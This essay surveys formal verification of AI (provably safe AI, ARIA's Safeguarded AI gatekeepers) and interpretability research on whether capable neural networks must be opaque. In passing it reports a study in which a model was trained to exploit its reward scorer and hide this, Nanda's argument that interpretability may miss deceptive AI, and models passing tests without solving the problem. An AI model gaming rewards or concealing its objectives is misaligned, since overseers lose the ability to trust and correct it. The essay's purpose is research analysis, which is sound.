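Schumann also described the mid-air collision over Überlingen. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them how to avoid it. Researchers had studied this system formally in great detail, but the pilots received conflicting instructions from it and from understaffed air traffic control. The wider system included people, and Schumann thought engineers still could not model human behaviour well.

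Robots in open environments raise a similar difficulty. Levitt (1999) argued that nobody could give a robot on ordinary roads or in people's homes advance models of everything it might meet. When Muehlhauser put this argument to Klein, Klein replied that designers can handle whole classes of events. A car can brake for an obstacle without identifying it as an animal, debris or a child. But he said that if a system's own behaviour is truly unexpected, nobody can verify that it is safe, and people would have to deal with it more like another person than like a machine.

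### Provably safe AI and its critics

Ten years later, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee that people can control AGI. An AI would discover how to do a task, then write a program to do it and a proof that the program meets a specification. Humans would control the specification, with help from AI. Computer hardware would check each proof and run the program only if the proof passed. The programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider "far too messy" to verify easily.

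The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One checker for a large body of mathematics is only 300 lines long. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove a false theorem, so people can use its proofs without trusting the AI.

This is correct, but an AI can still prove a true theorem about a bad specification. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but Rabin's critics show how much such a specification can leave out.

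*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches that combine a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both. The verifier can give a probabilistic guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of some failure is at most 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

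Andrew Dickson criticized both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that the proofs would be about a simplified model rather than the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed. He also doubted that anyone could gather enough data to model the most serious threats, or could tell whether a given machine was the one described in the proof.

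*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, a model that shows only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the danger starts at 60.

The co-author applied this to viruses. Dickson thought predicting whether a new virus would harm people required simulating an entire human body. The co-author proposed checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. As described, it covers only entry into cells, so a DNA sequence that encodes a poison would need a separate check.

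A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that the models behind such guarantees could be both true and informative, and added that monitoring the running system would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is weak, because a guarantee that depends on a model gives engineers a good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. The objection to the models is more serious. A proof that the temperature stays below 50 degrees may be correct, but it is useless if the danger starts at 45, and nobody knows in advance how many important problems will be like this.

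The co-author conceded that the approach suits problems that depend on the choices of particular people much less than it suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand fairly well. The approach is meant to contain a dangerous AI while people use its answers, and does not try to give the AI good goals.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024. Its original aim was to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

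The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million intended for specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof. She considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and made cybersecurity the first application. In August 2026, ARIA merged the research area into a broader one without cutting active funding. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

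The programme now starts with software, where even Dickson thinks proof works. But ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, so the change is not evidence that the agency accepted his argument about the physical world.

### What AI changes

The obstacles that Muehlhauser and the specialists he interviewed described in 2013 and 2014 were cost, scale and specification. AI has helped most with cost. Tegmark and Omohundro report that the share of theorems AI could prove in one standard mathematical collection rose from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. Ammann cites work in which AI systems were writing formal proofs at the level of mathematical olympiads by late 2025. Dalrymple pointed out that proofs also make good training material. An AI can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but this is much harder when it must prove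 that its code works in every case.

Software urgently needs such help. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The toolkit has almost twice as much code as the original seL4 proof covered, and that proof took 11 person-years.

Making proofs cheaper increases the size of the systems that can be verified by less than one might expect. Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. If AI made each unit of work 100 times cheaper, the same budget would pay for a specification only ten times as large. In 2014 Muehlhauser imagined a core at least 100 times the size of seL4. If its specification grew in proportion, each unit of work would have to be at least 10,000 times cheaper for the core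 to cost the same to verify as seL4 did.

Dividing a system into independent modules greatly reduces the work of verifying it. In the ideal case, ten modules the size of seL4 would take ten times the work of one, rather than a hundred times. Heiser's group is trying this with LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Most components in one of its reference designs have fewer than 500 lines of code, and early trials suggest that automated tools can verify such components separately because seL4 isolates them from one another. The group expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

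Neural networks have no natural modules of this kind, but engineers can still prove some things about them. In the airbag controller's unit, tanh(1.7*a* − 0.4*b* + 0.2), if *a* is between 0.5 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1, the expression in brackets must lie between 0.65 and 1.9, so the output must lie between about 0.57 and 0.96. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and engineers need the network's numbers to construct it but don't need to know what those numbers mean. In a large network, though, these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are useless, and the method is not practical for large language models.

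Ammann's programme is backing another approach for networks that control physical systems. Suppose a network is meant to keep a drone hovering at one point. If engineers can find a quantity, calculated from the drone's position and speed, that is zero only when the drone hovers there and provably shrinks by at least 1% at every step, the drone must settle at that point whatever the network is doing internally. Finding such a quantity is hard, but AI can search for it and a small program can check the result. This eases the problem of scale for controllers with a clear task. The proof doesn't require engineers to understand the network, which stays as opaque as before. Researchers who want proofs about a network's internal reasoning, as well as its behaviour, would first have to interpret it.

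Specification has improved least. AI can suggest counterexamples and unstated assumptions, and Ammann's programme is funding tools for this. But she expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. Those may be a few lines long for a hovering drone, but the co-author who answered Dickson thought that formally specifying safety for a chatbot looked intractable.

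## Must capable AI be opaque?

Engineers can sometimes prove how a neural network will behave without understanding it any better. Muehlhauser claimed more broadly that AI's most powerful methods tend to be hard to understand. He cited a general statement in Nusser's thesis and the graph by Schultz and Cronin, but neither gives the size of the trade-off between power and transparency.

### The evidence for a trade-off

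Schultz and Cronin worked on predicting how toxic a chemical is from its structure. Muehlhauser describes their graph on MIRI's blog without mentioning units or measurements for either axis. Nobody has a standard way to measure "robustness" across many kinds of problem, so Schultz and Cronin probably placed the methods by judgement. Muehlhauser counts four methods but explains five abbreviations, which stand for genetic algorithms, neural networks and three kinds of linear statistics. The list includes no decision tree, Bayesian network or logic-based system, although he presents all of these as relatively transparent. Robustness also differs from accuracy, since a method that suits many problems may not be the best at any of them.

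Nusser's own experiments, which grew out of work on airbags, are better evidence, but the post doesn't mention their results. Nusser, Otte and colleagues explain in *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* that in a frontal crash the controller has to trigger the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds and has only one chance to do so. Crash data are scarce, so experts need to see what the controller would do with readings that no test has produced.

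Nusser's solution was to combine small models that each use only two or three inputs. An expert can look at a plot of a two-input model and check its decisions everywhere, including where there are no data. Nusser and colleagues demonstrated this on 250 artificial points, 100 in a central cluster and 150 in three clusters around it. The first two-input model missed 53 of the outer points. A second model, trained only on the points the first had assigned to the centre, reduced the misses to four.

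Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann compared this approach with others in a paper for Okun and Valentini's *Workshop on Supervised and Unsupervised Ensemble Methods and their Applications* (2008). They tested three versions of the readable ensemble against a support vector machine that used every input and an ordinary decision tree. These are the average percentages of cases each method got wrong, with the best of the three ensembles in each row:

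| Data set | Two-input ensemble | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 3.21 | 2.96 | 4.05 |
| Irises | 3.50 | 3.04 | 6.37 |
| Wines | 1.62 | 0.19 | 2.75 |
| Skin diseases | 1.39 | 0.30 | 3.14 |
| Image textures | 3.35 | 1.12 | 11.02 |
| Patients after surgery | 25.13 | 23.23 | 73.67 |

The support vector machine did best every time, but never by more than about two percentage points. On the skin diseases, the gap was roughly five mistakes versus one among 366 patients.

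The gap almost disappears for the most serious mistakes. Nusser's team ranked the classes by how serious it would be to miss them, and separately counted the errors that violated this ranking. One version of the ensemble, designed around the ranking, made fewer of these errors than the support vector machine on three data sets, the same number on one, and slightly more on two. The trade-off was more mistakes overall, including an error rate of 6.77% on the skin diseases.

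These figures have a serious weakness, because the team trained each model on 90% of the cases and then computed its error on all of them. This favours methods flexible enough to fit their training cases closely. If the support vector machine made no mistakes on the skin cases it had trained on, its 0.30% error overall would mean 3% on the cases it hadn't seen. But the team also chose settings to suit the small models, which may have made the support vector machine less accurate. The experiments suggest that the trade-off was real but small on these problems, but they don't establish which method would do better on new cases.

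Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. When such data are well prepared, short lists of rules often predict about as accurately as neural networks.

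Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An algorithm that Rudin helped develop learned three rules from Florida records. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin's explanation is that many models often fit a limited data set almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

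This is a good reason to try a readable model first for a job like airbag control, which has a handful of sensors, but it doesn't show whether language models must be opaque. Every column in the court records already has a meaning, whereas a language model receives a sequence of word fragments, and the meaning of "bank" depends on whether the other words are about rivers or money. The model has to learn how to pick out what matters in the text, and people find this part of it hard to read. Nobody has built a list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation nearly as well, so there is no readable alternative to compare it with.

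### What happens at scale

The first doubt Muehlhauser raised in the post was that even a readable method may not stay readable as it grows. When he asked Klein about this, Klein told MIRI that transparency probably depends on complexity, which tends to increase with scale. Klein thought designers could recover some transparency by hiding detail, as in his Underground map example, and by deciding in advance which parts of a system can affect which others.

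For example, a device might have to keep a log that no other component can alter. In a system built as one block, engineers would have to check every component that can write files. If all writes go through a small filter that rejects writes to the log, engineers need to check only the filter and the operating system that stops other components from bypassing it.

Fisher told MIRI that rules can stay readable while proofs about them become impractical, and arithmetic shows how. Someone who reads one rule a minute for eight hours a day will finish 100,000 rules in about 208 working days. But those rules form about five billion pairs, any of which might interact badly, so an engineer could understand every rule and still not understand the system.

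Klein's remedies work because people design the divisions into the system. Nobody designs the inside of a neural network this way, so researchers have to look for useful divisions after training, and there may not be any.

### Opening a network after training

Muehlhauser cited two early attempts. One of them, Taylor (2005), proposed extracting rules from a neural network so that engineers could analyse the rules formally. A common way to extract them is to run the network on many inputs and fit a short list of rules to its answers.

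A rule extracted from a network can differ from the network itself, as the airbag unit from earlier, tanh(1.7*a* − 0.4*b* + 0.2), shows. Suppose the airbag fires when the output is above 0.8. Someone who tries many readings might conclude that it fires whenever *a* is above 0.65, which is usually right. But if *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.9, the output is only about 0.77, and the airbag doesn't fire. Proving something about the extracted rule therefore wouldn't prove it about the network. Rudin made the same objection to explanations of black boxes in general. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, and an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

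The other method, in lecture notes by Andrew Ng (2011), is to find the input that most excites a particular unit. For a unit in the first layer there is a formula. Among all inputs whose squares add up to at most 1, the one that excites the unit most has the values

*x*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ / √(Σ *w*ₖ²),

where *w*ⱼ is the weight on input *j*. For the airbag unit this gives *a* ≈ 0.97 and *b* ≈ −0.23. If zero stands for an average reading, the unit responds mainly to a high reading from sensor *a*, and a little more if *b* is low. Ng applied the formula to 100 units trained on small patches of photographs and found that they responded to edges at different positions and angles.

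This method works on the network itself, so it avoids the problem with extracted rules. But it shows only the input that activates a unit most strongly, not what else activates it or how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

Interpretability researchers now trace how units in a network affect one another, then change something inside the network to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. If it does, that is much stronger evidence for the explanation than its plausibility alone.

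Researchers soon found that a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

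### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method, with about 30 million features, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had worked out the state as an intermediate step.

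The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Muehlhauser remarks that people can at least query a Bayesian network about what it "believes". People can query a language model too, but its account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

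The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

A different approach is to train networks to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each task, they then removed the parts of the model it didn't need. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model with similar overall performance. In one case, they could follow every step the model took to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark.

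This comes much closer to measuring the trade-off than Schultz and Cronin's graph does. For models of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the model easier to read but less capable. Larger models did better on both counts, but the team could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, an increase hardly any developer would accept.

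Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) suggests that this sacrifice may be unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined InceptionV1 and concluded that researchers had misread it. For example, a neuron thought to detect both cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

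Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, and greater readability was a side effect. If changes that help performance generally also help transparency, that is evidence against the common view. Cammarata extends the argument to language models and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activity separately.

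Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support. In that study, AI agents wrote short descriptions of a language model's neurons, and the researchers tested how well those descriptions predicted when each neuron would fire. They found that neurons were predictable from short descriptions. Cammarata co-authored the paper, so it is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) is more independent, and it found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

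### Whether the methods miss too much

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. A person could likewise understand most of Muehlhauser's 100,000 rules without knowing how they work together.

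Methods that replace part of a model measurably reduce its performance. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The model then performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so what the autoencoder left out evidently contributed to performance.

Studying neurons directly avoids that loss, but a description of a neuron can still be incomplete. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time, which is good enough for most research. But assurance is largely about rare cases, and an engineer who trusted the label would miss the response to tornadoes.

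In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the objection that matters most for assurance. If researchers look inside a model and find no sign of deception, they can't tell whether there is none or their tools missed it. Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several.

A rough calculation shows how quickly gaps add up. Suppose researchers have correctly explained 90% of a model's neurons, and that recognising some dangerous mechanism requires understanding all ten of the neurons in it. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that they have explained all ten is

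0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

In practice, finding three or four suspicious neurons might be enough to warn of a problem. But explaining 90% of a system's parts doesn't justify 90% confidence that the whole system is free of faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for certification needs that kind of confidence. They judged AI too poorly understood to provide it, and none of these results gives them a strong reason to change their minds.

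Looking inside a model can still reveal things that are hard to find by testing. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send it prompts failed. The successful teams could search the training data, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success. But this is a direct comparison of the kind Muehlhauser's sources lacked, and the result favours access to a system's internals.

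### Amodei's version of the argument

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people who can see inside an AI can catch problems that its behaviour doesn't reveal. He and Muehlhauser agree on this central point. The two discussed transparency in 2013, but that isn't evidence that either took the argument from the other.

Muehlhauser wanted to fund both AI methods that are already transparent and research into making opaque ones transparent. Amodei takes large neural networks as given and puts his hopes in research into making them transparent. He also asks for less than the formal analysis Muehlhauser had in mind. He compares interpretability to an MRI scan, which helps doctors find what is wrong with a patient but can't prove that the patient is healthy.

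Amodei thought it might take 5 to 10 years to understand models reliably, and worried that very powerful AI would arrive sooner. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect "most model problems" by 2027. Meeting that goal would be a large advance, but detecting most problems would still fall far short of the standards regulators apply to aircraft.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, which draws on Amodei's essay, comes closer to Muehlhauser's first proposal. It recommends that US agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. Agencies would need a way to rank systems by how well people understand them, and the memo concedes that such a ranking is still difficult to define.
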